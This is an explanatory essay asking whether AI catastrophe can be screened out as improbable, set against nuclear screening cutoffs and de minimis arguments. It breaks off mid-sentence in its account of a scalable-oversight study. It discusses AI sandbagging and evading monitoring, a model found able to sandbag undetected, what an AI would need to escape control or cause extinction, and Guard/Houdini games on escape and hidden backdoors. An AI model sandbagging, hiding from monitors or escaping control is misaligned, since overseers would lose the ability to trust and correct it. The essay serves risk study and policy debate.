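# Can AI catastrophe be treated as too improbable to regulate?

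## How regulators screen out improbable events

A screening cutoff is a probability below which a regulator lets the operator of a hazardous plant leave an event out of further safety analysis. Nuclear regulators rely heavily on these cutoffs. A reactor's owner must study earthquakes and floods in detail, but can stop analyzing falling satellites once a rough calculation shows that the chance of a damaging hit is below the cutoff. Most of these cutoffs are between one in a million and one in a hundred million per year. Risk analysts use a related term, de minimis, for a risk too small to deserve attention or regulation.

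Some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence could help people kill on a large scale or could escape human control. Others find both ideas far-fetched. If the sceptics could estimate a low enough probability for these events, a developer or regulator might set them aside, as nuclear engineers set aside falling satellites, and focus on more ordinary harms. Whether that could be justified depends on what AI systems can do and on what the nuclear procedure requires, which is a good deal more than a low probability estimate.

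### What a cutoff is for

Analysts cannot model every event that might damage a reactor. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey of practice in several countries, gives this as the reason for screening, which lets analysts focus on events frequent and harmful enough to warrant extra protection. The US Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Frequency Screening Guidelines* (1996), part of a standard on aircraft crashes, aims for "efficient resource allocation" and treats a scenario below the frequency threshold as safe enough that further analysis would waste money. Screening out an event is therefore a judgment about how analysts should spend their time and does not guarantee that the event will never happen, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out when it defined "unlikely".

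A cutoff is different from a limit on tolerable risk, though people often confuse the two. Britain has the best-known limits of that kind, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) restates them in a consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). A risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million per year. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more, the corresponding levels are one in 100,000 and one in ten million per year. ONR now calls the lower level the "regulatory focus level" because inspectors are not to spend effort on reducing risks already below it.

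This holds only if the estimate is credible. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR lets its inspectors focus on the hazard and give less weight to the probability. Like a screening cutoff, the lower line limits what regulators spend attention on, but it applies to the total risk from accidents at the end of the analysis, whereas a cutoff applies to one event near the beginning.

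Design targets differ from screening cutoffs. British plants must withstand natural hazards of a severity expected to be exceeded no more than once in 10,000 years. For other hazards, the figure is once in 100,000 years. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020) attributes the difference to the difficulty of characterising natural hazards rarer than once in 10,000 years. A flood with a yearly chance of one in 50,000 is therefore too rare to fall within the design target, but far more likely than any screening cutoff. Builders need not design the plant to withstand it fully, but analysts must still consider it.

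The rules for Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site that the United States chose for its nuclear waste, include both a limit on harm and a cutoff for improbable events. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) limits the radiation that people nearby may receive from the repository to 15 millirem a year during its first 10,000 years. The Department of Energy has to calculate the dose to show that the repository meets this limit, and the cutoff determines which eruptions and earthquakes the calculation must include.

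### The procedure, step by step

Screening begins with a list of external hazards, meaning hazards that originate outside the plant. One American catalogue described by the Nuclear Energy Agency has 68. *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium* (Golovchuk and Van Opstal, 2018) shows the whole procedure, starting from 73 natural and 24 man-made hazards for the two Belgian sites, Tihange and Doel.

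Golovchuk and Van Opstal first removed hazards that could not physically occur. Neither site has permafrost or avalanches. Tihange stands on a river, so storm surges from the sea cannot reach it. Volcanoes were harder to exclude, since international guidance calls for considering ash from active volcanoes up to 300 km away and a volcanic field in Germany lies about 125 km from Tihange. They dropped the hazard anyway, citing the low chance of an eruption, the prevailing wind and the fact that most ash from a past eruption fell close to the volcano. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests on the hazard being unlikely rather than impossible, as an avalanche is on flat ground.

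The screening then removed hazards that develop slowly enough for staff to respond (such as rodent infestation), hazards milder than those the plant already withstands, and hazards that another entry on the list already covers.

Regulators needed numbers for much of what remained, and the usual tool here is a bounding argument, which shows that a risk cannot exceed some value even on pessimistic assumptions. For example, between 100 and 150 tons of debris from satellites and other space objects re-enter the atmosphere each year, and most of it burns up. Even if all 150 tons came down and completely destroyed a combined area of one square kilometre, the yearly chance of the destruction falling on a given site of that size would be about 1 in 510 million, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, because the Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres. The argument is convincing because the probability is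 tiny even under such an absurdly pessimistic assumption.

The engineers then compared each result with a cutoff. The cutoff for a hazard's frequency was 10⁻⁶ per year (one in a million), tightened to 10⁻⁷ where a slightly stronger event might cause a sudden jump in damage. The cutoff for core damage, the overheating that ruins a reactor's fuel, was about 10⁻⁷ per year. The engineers said these figures were "not intended to be sharp lines". The American standard has one more step, in which someone walks around the plant and its surroundings to confirm that the reasons for dropping each hazard hold there.

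Four families of hazard survived in Belgium: earthquakes, external floods, loss of the plant's main source of cooling water and loss of outside electricity.

### The numbers and their units

| Where the cutoff applies | Cutoff per year | What has to be rarer than the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Older US reactors | 10⁻⁶ | Core damage from the hazard |
| An earlier US technical report | 10⁻⁷ | Core damage from the hazard |
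| Existing reactors in Canada | 10⁻⁷ | A large release of radioactivity |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁹ | Core or fuel damage from the hazard |
| US Department of Energy sites | 10⁻⁶ | An aircraft hitting the facility |
| Yucca Mountain | 10⁻⁸ | The event itself |

The last column matters as much as the middle one, because an aircraft hitting a building at 10⁻⁶ per year is much less dangerous than a core melting at 10⁻⁶ per year. Many crashes would not melt anything. The American reactor standard allows for this with an alternative test. A hazard also passes if the event the plant was designed for happens less than once in 100,000 years and would damage the core less than one time in ten, which together put the frequency of core damage below 10⁻⁶ per year.

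Under NRC's regulation *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), DOE's assessments of Yucca Mountain "shall not include" events with less than one chance in 100,000,000 per year. Reactor operators are permitted, but not required, to exclude improbable events. Events with between one chance in 100,000,000 and one chance in 100,000 per year are classed as "unlikely", and DOE leaves them out only when it tests the repository against the separate standards for ground water and for human intrusion, which means someone breaching the repository. EPA excludes human intrusion itself from the ordinary list of events.

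Treating one in a million as the point where a risk stops mattering is a convention. DOE acknowledges that no screening value is universally accepted. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many of the documents it surveyed gave no reason for the value they set. Almost none dealt with uncertainty, and it was typically unclear whether the cutoff applied to a mean, a median or an upper bound. These can differ greatly for a hazard with a wide range of plausible frequencies.

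An event's absence from a nuclear risk assessment also doesn't mean that anyone judged it improbable. These assessments typically leave out wars and pandemics, which the Agency itself says recur every few decades or centuries.

### Why safer plants face a lower cutoff

The cutoff of 10⁻⁶ for older American plants makes sense when compared with the total core damage frequency that the NRC treats as the upper limit for certain voluntary programmes, which is 10⁻⁴ per year (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026, *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV*). A hazard below the cutoff adds less than 1% of that limit.

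Newer reactors are much safer. For Westinghouse's AP1000, the estimated frequency of core damage from faults inside the plant is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Under the old cutoff, analysts could ignore a hazard of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year, more than double the total from internal faults. So NRC guidance ties the cutoff to the plant's baseline risk. For a plant with a baseline near 10⁻⁶ per year, the cutoff falls to about 10⁻⁸.

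The lower threshold for new plants makes it harder to justify screening out some improbable events. Fiely and colleagues estimated a combined frequency of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year for meteorite impacts that would devastate a site. That is well below the threshold for an older plant but above the one for a new plant, although the chance of a strike is the same for both.

The paper, written by Westinghouse employees, argues for easing the rule because the extra analysis takes up engineers' time without measurably improving public safety. It also proposes screening out any hazard that would devastate a continent or the planet, such as a meteorite more than 1.5 km across, because a damaged reactor would hardly matter by then. This is sensible for a reactor, but it doesn't help with AI, where a catastrophe on that scale would itself be the harm in question.

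### What the successful arguments rest on

A large enough solar flare could cut a nuclear plant's outside power and damage its instruments. Astronomers have watched the Sun directly for four centuries without recording the sunspots that such a flare would need. Fiely and colleagues turn this record into a frequency with a standard statistical rule, which adds half an event to the count so that an empty record does not yield zero. The result is 0.5 / 400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ per year, or one in 800. Engineers calculate that a reactor that loses outside power and instruments in this way would suffer core damage about one time in a million, so the estimated frequency of core damage from such flares is roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Most of the reassurance comes from a detailed model of a machine that people designed and can inspect.

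Other cases rest on far thicker records. DOE's standard for aircraft crashes multiplies four factors, as EFCOG's *Overview of Potential Improvements to DOE-STD-3014*, by a group of DOE contractors, sets out:

F = N × P × f × A

Here F is the number of crashes into the facility per year, N the number of flights per year, P the crash rate per flight, f the chance that a crash falls on a given square mile nearby, and A the effective area of the target. The statistics behind N and P come from a country where small private aircraft alone made some 35 million landings a year around 1990, so even a crash rate of one in a million would produce dozens of crashes a year. Regulators can rule out permafrost in Belgium from geography alone, without such a record.

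A screening estimate also holds only while the system stays as it was when analysts studied it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees DOE's weapons sites, found that screening goes wrong in practice when conditions change. Its *Review of DOE Standard 3014* (2019) describes a contractor still using a 1999 crash analysis after activity at a nearby airport had grown by 50%. Since F rises in proportion to N, a building at 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year would have crossed the cutoff even if nothing about it had changed. A cutoff also gives contractors a reason to lower their estimates, and some had reduced A, the target area, without adequate justification, which brought their facilities below the cutoff.

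A further condition is that the hazard does not respond to the defences, which is so obvious in these cases that engineers seldom state it. A meteorite is no more likely to hit a thin wall than a thick one, and a river is no more likely to flood while the barrier is open for repair. Terrorists might exploit such weaknesses, and ONR has them assessed under other legislation.

### Many small risks can make a large one

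Screening hazards one at a time does not measure their combined frequency. In the Safety Board's simplest case, two buildings on a site each have a crash frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and both pass, though together they reach 10⁻⁶. If all 68 hazards in the American catalogue sat just under a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, they would add up to nearly 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, about two-thirds of the 10⁻⁴ limit for a whole plant. The real total is smaller because most hazards lie far below the cutoff, as the satellites do. It still has to be checked, and ONR expects operators to screen hazards in combination as well as individually.

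Risk also adds up over time. The Board's staff objected that an annual cutoff ignores how long a facility will stand. Over fifty years, a one-in-a-million annual chance becomes about one in 20,000.

### From reactors to AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies several ideas from older industries to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk threshold, or risk tolerance, is the most risk that a company or a society will accept, stated as a likelihood and a severity. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. It is used in place of a direct measure of risk because ability is easier to measure.

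The two scenarios that matter here are AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, and mass-casualty misuse, in which people use AI to kill many others, for example with a biological weapon. "Loss of control" is a wider term than takeover. It means that humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems, and it includes episodes from which people recover.

AI misuse and AI takeover differ in severity from a reactor accident and from each other. Misuse ranges from an attack that kills 100 people, where ONR's levels for large accidents begin, to an engineered pandemic that kills millions. Takeover belongs at the top of any scale even if nobody dies, because it would affect everyone and would last. A probability cutoff that suits a reactor accident therefore may not suit a pandemic. ONR's lower level for 100 deaths is 10⁻⁷ per year, or 10⁻⁵ expected deaths per year.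 Keeping expected deaths the same for an event that kills a million people would require a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹ per year. ONR draws no such line, and there are other ways to scale a limit.

Units need equal care. If the probability of an event in one year is p, and it stays constant, the probability over n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ np, when np is small.

For Yucca Mountain, an earlier version of the NRC's *Limits on performance assessments* set the cutoff for considering an event at one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. That averages 10⁻⁸ per year, the figure in the current rule.

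A person who gives AI takeover a 1% chance over the next decade is estimating a risk of about 10⁻³ per year, a thousand times the cutoff for older American reactors. Even a chance of one in 10,000 over the decade, which sounds negligible, is about 10⁻⁵ per year, ten times the cutoff.

If companies release m frontier models in a year and each has a probability q of causing the catastrophe at some point while it is in use, the combined probability is at most m × q. With twenty releases a year, keeping the total for each year's releases under 10⁻⁶ means allowing each model no more than 5 × 10⁻⁸, if all get an equal share. Models built by similar methods may share faults and so tend to fail together, which would make the true total lower than the sum. A model can also stay in use for a long time, because once a company publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with a copy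 can keep running it. The yearly probability p is unlikely to stay constant while each generation of models is more capable than the last, so an estimate for this year's models is a poor guide to the risk over the decade.

The question is therefore whether a developer or regulator could show that the yearly probability of AI takeover, or of mass-casualty misuse, is below a cutoff somewhere between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ when added up over every frontier model in use. The argument would have to be as sound as the ones used to screen out satellites and avalanches.

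## The case for treating AI catastrophe as negligible

Belgian engineers ruled out storm surges at the Tihange nuclear plant without estimating their probability, because the sea cannot reach the site. An inability argument about an AI model has the same form. If the model cannot carry out a step the harm requires, it cannot cause the harm, whatever its users want. Of the reasons for setting AI catastrophe aside, this one comes closest to a true screening argument, because it requires no accident record and no guess about anyone's motives.

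### Models too weak to be dangerous

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. The chance that an attacker completes all six is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing the earlier ones. If any p is zero, so is P, and nobody needs to know the others. But a stage that defeats a novice may not defeat a trained microbiologist, and attackers can complete some stages in several ways. The argument therefore has to cover every kind of attacker and close every route.

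*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if all restrictions were removed. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out any of the listed plans. The model must fail these tasks even after further training on them. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as good at inventing plans as real attackers are. Tihange's engineers did not need similar evidence, because the plant's distance from the sea will not change during its lifetime.

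The argument suited the models of 2024. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues used the argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) to sketch a safety case for a typical frontier model of the time, though they did not vouch for the sketch's soundness. Goemans and colleagues wrote a version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). At the time, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model as able to help experts with planning related to known biological threats. OpenAI later judged early versions of its deep research tool to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records.

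Developers have since placed many of their models above their own capability thresholds. The table lists some of their findings. Those up to April 2026 come from Anterola and colleagues, and the later ones come from Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Ability in question | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|
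| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Crossed, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 (2025) | The same | Treated as crossed, without definitive evidence |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Helping people with low to medium resources do severe harm with such weapons | Not reached |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Crossed |
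| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Automating AI research | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Crossed |

Crossing a threshold does not put the probability of catastrophe above one in a million per year. A novice with excellent advice still has to produce a pathogen and spread it. But the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. It has to rely on safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, and somebody must estimate how often these fail. If a model raises an attacker's chance of completing one stage from 10% to 50%, the chance of completing the whole attack rises fivefold, and whether the result is still negligible depends on the probabilities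 of the other stages. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply this method to biology and found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, and researchers have not agreed on how to test how much AI helps with the later, more physical stages.

The remaining claim about biology is that models cannot yet replace experts in designing novel weapons. That boundary is shaky. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" give significant help of this kind if one reads its threshold literally, though it thinks the literal reading misses the risk the policy is about. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, asked for new tests and independent risk assessments.

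A model may also cross no threshold for a risk because its developer has not set one. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts, compared with two out of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only GPT-5.5 crossed a cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy for its models did not include one.

The argument has lasted longer for AI takeover. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend could do severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It also argued that Gemini's test results show the model lacks at least one of these. Barrett and colleagues examined the case for three months and concluded, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), that the tests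 gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does poorly on tasks like those DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use.

The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after running bad code for 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, which counts against DeepMind's claim about severe harm in general. The examples are less relevant to takeover, because people recovered from both. An AI system trying to keep control would presumably have to hide its actions until nobody could stop it.

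That makes stealth the ability to test for, but a model that has it could also hide what it can do during a test. A failed task is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. DeepMind had not shown that Gemini wasn't sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. OpenAI did test GPT-6 Astra for this and found that the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The company also judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor, so there is no sign that it sandbags of its own accord. Still, concluding that Astra lacks an ability now depends partly on trusting its motives, which an inability argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

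The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts published in February, concluded that current systems could not cause loss of control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would first have to become far better at planning over long periods, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, reaching outside systems and stopping people from switching it off. These limits give good reason to think that the models of early 2026 could not take over. They do little to justify leaving takeover out of future safety analysis, because developers are trying to build several of these abilities, including planning and access to other systems, which make AI agents useful.

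### RAND's search for a path to extinction

Other sceptics accept that AI will become far more capable but doubt that even a hostile, very capable system could kill everyone. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three-person team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would have a motive to.

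Their nuclear war argument is a proper bounding argument, like the one about falling satellites. They assumed the hypothetical AI had all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads and concluded that some people would most likely still survive. Humans are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

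The bound failed for pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and the RAND team thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But they judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as concluding that "we cannot rule out the possibility."

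The climate scenario fit the hypothesis less well. Ordinary carbon emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases would. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. RAND's team called this "a true extinction threat", although it was unclear to them what AI would contribute.

In all three scenarios the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide from them, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. This is another inability argument, and it is strong for today's systems because data centres need people to keep the power on. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally".

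A sceptic can fairly conclude from the study that extinction is much harder to bring about than films suggest, but that falls well short of justifying a screening cutoff. RAND's team gave no probability. They examined only three methods, whereas nuclear engineers start from a long list of hazards to avoid missing one. They also acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic. Most importantly, they set the bar at the death of every human being. By that standard, a pandemic that killed 99.99% of humanity would be survivable, though it would be mass-casualty misuse by any definition. Takeover need not involve mass killing, as conquerors throughout history have found it enough to make resistance hopeless. Vermeer opposes halting AI development but supports spending on AI safety research, which suggests that Vermeer does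 not consider the risk negligible.

### Is the risk too speculative to count?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The best case for this view starts from the fact that attention is limited, which is also the reason nuclear regulators give for screening. AI already causes harms that people can document, whereas catastrophe scenarios come largely from thought experiments, and time spent on them leaves less for addressing present harms. The editorial added that talk of all-powerful machines benefits technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

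Some sceptics went further and argued that dangerous systems were a long way off. A 2025 article from the think tank Brookings made this case, pointing out that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023 and that GPT-4.5 had been only a modest advance. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but the following year OpenAI released a model that could break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

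Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" and expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did. They object to basing policy on probabilities that nobody can verify. They do not claim to have shown that catastrophe is too improbable to plan for, though they are often counted among those who dismiss the risk.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023), a philosopher who helped lead two Cambridge centres on AI and extreme risks, replied directly to *Nature*. Price argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Those who want to set aside a risk to everyone alive therefore have to meet a very high standard of proof, just as a criminal court demands more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In Price's view, *Nature*'s editors did not have the expertise to meet that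 standard. Leading AI researchers disagree about the risk, and an editorial cannot settle the disagreement by calling one side's worries fearmongering.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to how low the bar should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly one accident per ten million flights, which Price offers as an upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. This is a risk per flight, and airlines as a group still have about three accidents a year, so applying it to AI requires deciding what counts as a flight. If each frontier model release counts as one, twenty releases a year would give a total risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is above the cutoff for older American reactors.

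Price's more useful example here is the space shuttle. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per launch. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers after the *Challenger* disaster, they put it at about one in 100. The managers' estimate was comfortably low enough to justify launching, but it was too low by a factor of about a thousand.

An obvious objection to the principle is that if a large enough catastrophe counts at any probability, anyone can block any project by imagining a terrible enough result. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger talks a victim into handing over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but answers that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster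 are "very far from tiny".

This answer depends on the experts' estimates, so a sceptic who thinks those are guesswork will not accept it. Price also still needs to explain when a risk becomes small enough for the principle to stop applying. But Price is asking people to investigate the risk and prepare for it, alongside the harms AI does today, which is far less burdensome than a ban. Calling the risk speculative doesn't defeat this proposal, because it means that nobody has measured the risk well, and that is a reason to investigate it, just as a poorly measured flood risk at a nuclear plant is a reason to study the river.

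### Ignoring tiny probabilities on principle

Some people defend ignoring de minimis risks as a general rule. An early version is a 1979 editorial by Cyril Comar, reprinted in *De Minimis Risk* (Whipple 1987), a collection of papers from a workshop that American regulators helped to sponsor. Comar proposed eliminating risks of death above about one in 10,000 per year unless the benefits were clearly overriding, and ignoring for the time being those below about one in 100,000. He argued that trying to reduce tiny risks can leave people less safe overall, because it uses up money and effort needed for larger ones. But he thought people should still eliminate a small risk if it brings no benefit or is easy to avoid.

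Comar was thinking of risks to individuals, such as a chemical that might harm a few people among millions. His rule works badly for a catastrophe that strikes everyone at once. If AI had a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing all eight billion people, each person's risk would equal Comar's lower limit, but the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year. In practice, regulators had already taken into account how many people a risk affected. Two of the studies in Whipple's collection found that American agencies usually acted on a lifetime risk above one in a million when it fell on the whole population, but often tolerated one in 10,000 when it fell on a small group. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that no single number would suit every case.

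Philosophers also want a cutoff below which risks can be ignored because, without one, a minute chance of an enormous gain or loss can outweigh every ordinary consideration, as in Pascal's mugging. Martin Peterson argued in 2002 that any exact limit is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ is ignorable and one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶ is not. He proposed a vague limit instead. Some risks, such as a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹², are clearly negligible, just as some men are clearly bald.

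Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject the vague limit as well. They point out that whether a probability is negligible depends on how many people face it. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a 10⁻¹² chance of death for each would mean a hundred million expected deaths. So the limit must vary with context, and its defenders have to choose the context. Suppose a chemical gives each exposed person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A town of 1,000 people might sensibly ignore it. But if 5,000 such towns do the same, the chance that at least one person dies is over 99%, which nobody would call negligible. The alternative is to apply the rule to the combined risk to everyone, from future decisions as well as present ones. No regulator can do that, and trying to would take more analysis than the rule saves.

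Another of their objections applies to rules that ignore small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical except that one has a minute chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. Under such a rule they are equally good, although the safer one is obviously better.

Terje Aven and Roger Seif defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded to their defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, proposes sorting risks by how abnormal they are, or roughly how much special explanation they would need if they happened. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object to that version too, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*. Even if it survived their objection, Smith's version would be awkward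 for AI sceptics, because a malicious person misusing a powerful tool needs no special explanation, however rarely it happens.

The objection about towns and chemicals is persuasive against treating each AI release separately. It is less persuasive against nuclear screening, where regulators can also check the combined total. An AI developer could in principle do the same.

But even if the defenders of the principle are right, they have shown only what to do with a probability already known to be tiny. Lundgren and Stefánsson compare two coins. One has passed every test of fairness, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Both get a probability of one half for heads, but only the first figure rests on knowledge of the coin. Similarly, a sceptic might assign a probability of 10⁻⁹ to AI takeover, and an engineer might assign the same probability to reactor core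 damage from a solar flare. The engineer can show how the reactor would respond to the flare, and the sceptic would need to show something comparable for an AI system before the principle could apply.

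## The case for a numeric limit that developers must prove they meet

An engineer who wants to leave solar flares out of a reactor's safety analysis has to show how the reactor would respond to one. Some AI researchers would place a similar duty on developers. Before building or releasing a powerful system, a company would have to prove that the yearly probability of catastrophe is below a stated number. That number would be a risk tolerance, meaning the highest acceptable probability, rather than a cutoff for screening hazards out of the analysis.

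### One in a hundred million

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants companies to prove they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He says they instead tell him the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and don't justify any of these numbers. Cumming (2025) reported his comments in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

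Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, gives Russell's reasoning. If one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That implies a present risk of about one in 1,000 per year, equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction over a century. If the 10% applied to a decade instead, the risk would be about one in 100 per year, and AI systems would be ten times further over the limit. Whitworth quotes estimates of 10% to 25% from the heads of AI companies, but none has a stated time period.

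Neither step of the derivation follows from nuclear rules. The American upper limit on core damage from all causes is 10⁻⁴ per year. Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter, and closer to Britain's lower level for accidents that kill 100 people. The second step is too lenient if the limit should depend on expected deaths, because scaling the British level to eight billion deaths gives about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Other industries are no firmer guide, since Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

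So Russell's figure is a judgement about what limit would be reasonable. It hardly needs to be exact for his purposes, since a risk of one in 1,000 per year would exceed the limit whether it was set at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁸. Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would probably be zero. Nobody could prove that a powerful technology carries no risk, which is a good reason to set a limit above zero. He has also urged governments to set a separate level for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. That would allow a looser limit for a damaging cyberattack than for extinction.

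Almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out. But inside an AI lab, the article adds, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Comparisons with other industries are easy to grasp, but they set a researcher's admission of ignorance beside a measurement such as an airline's accident rate, which comes from counting accidents.

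### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies themselves to calculate the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. His precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, which went ahead after the US government received assurances that the bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hopes that agreement among several companies on a figure would create the political will for global safety rules.

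The evidence for this precedent is weak. According to The Guardian, Compton recalled in 1959 that the odds had been slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark and three students put Compton's estimate at less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 33,000, and call the story apocryphal. The two figures differ by a factor of about 90.

Their paper, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, is about whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. The researchers had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

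- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a malicious function hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates events and decides who won.

They then gave each model a rating for each role, as chess federations do for players. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

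P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the two ratings are equal, the Guard has an even chance of winning, while a Houdini rated 400 points higher wins ten games in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They used the lines to estimate what would happen when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

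The calculation also allows supervision in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 80% of the time give 64% overall. The researchers chose the number of stages with the best odds and got these results:

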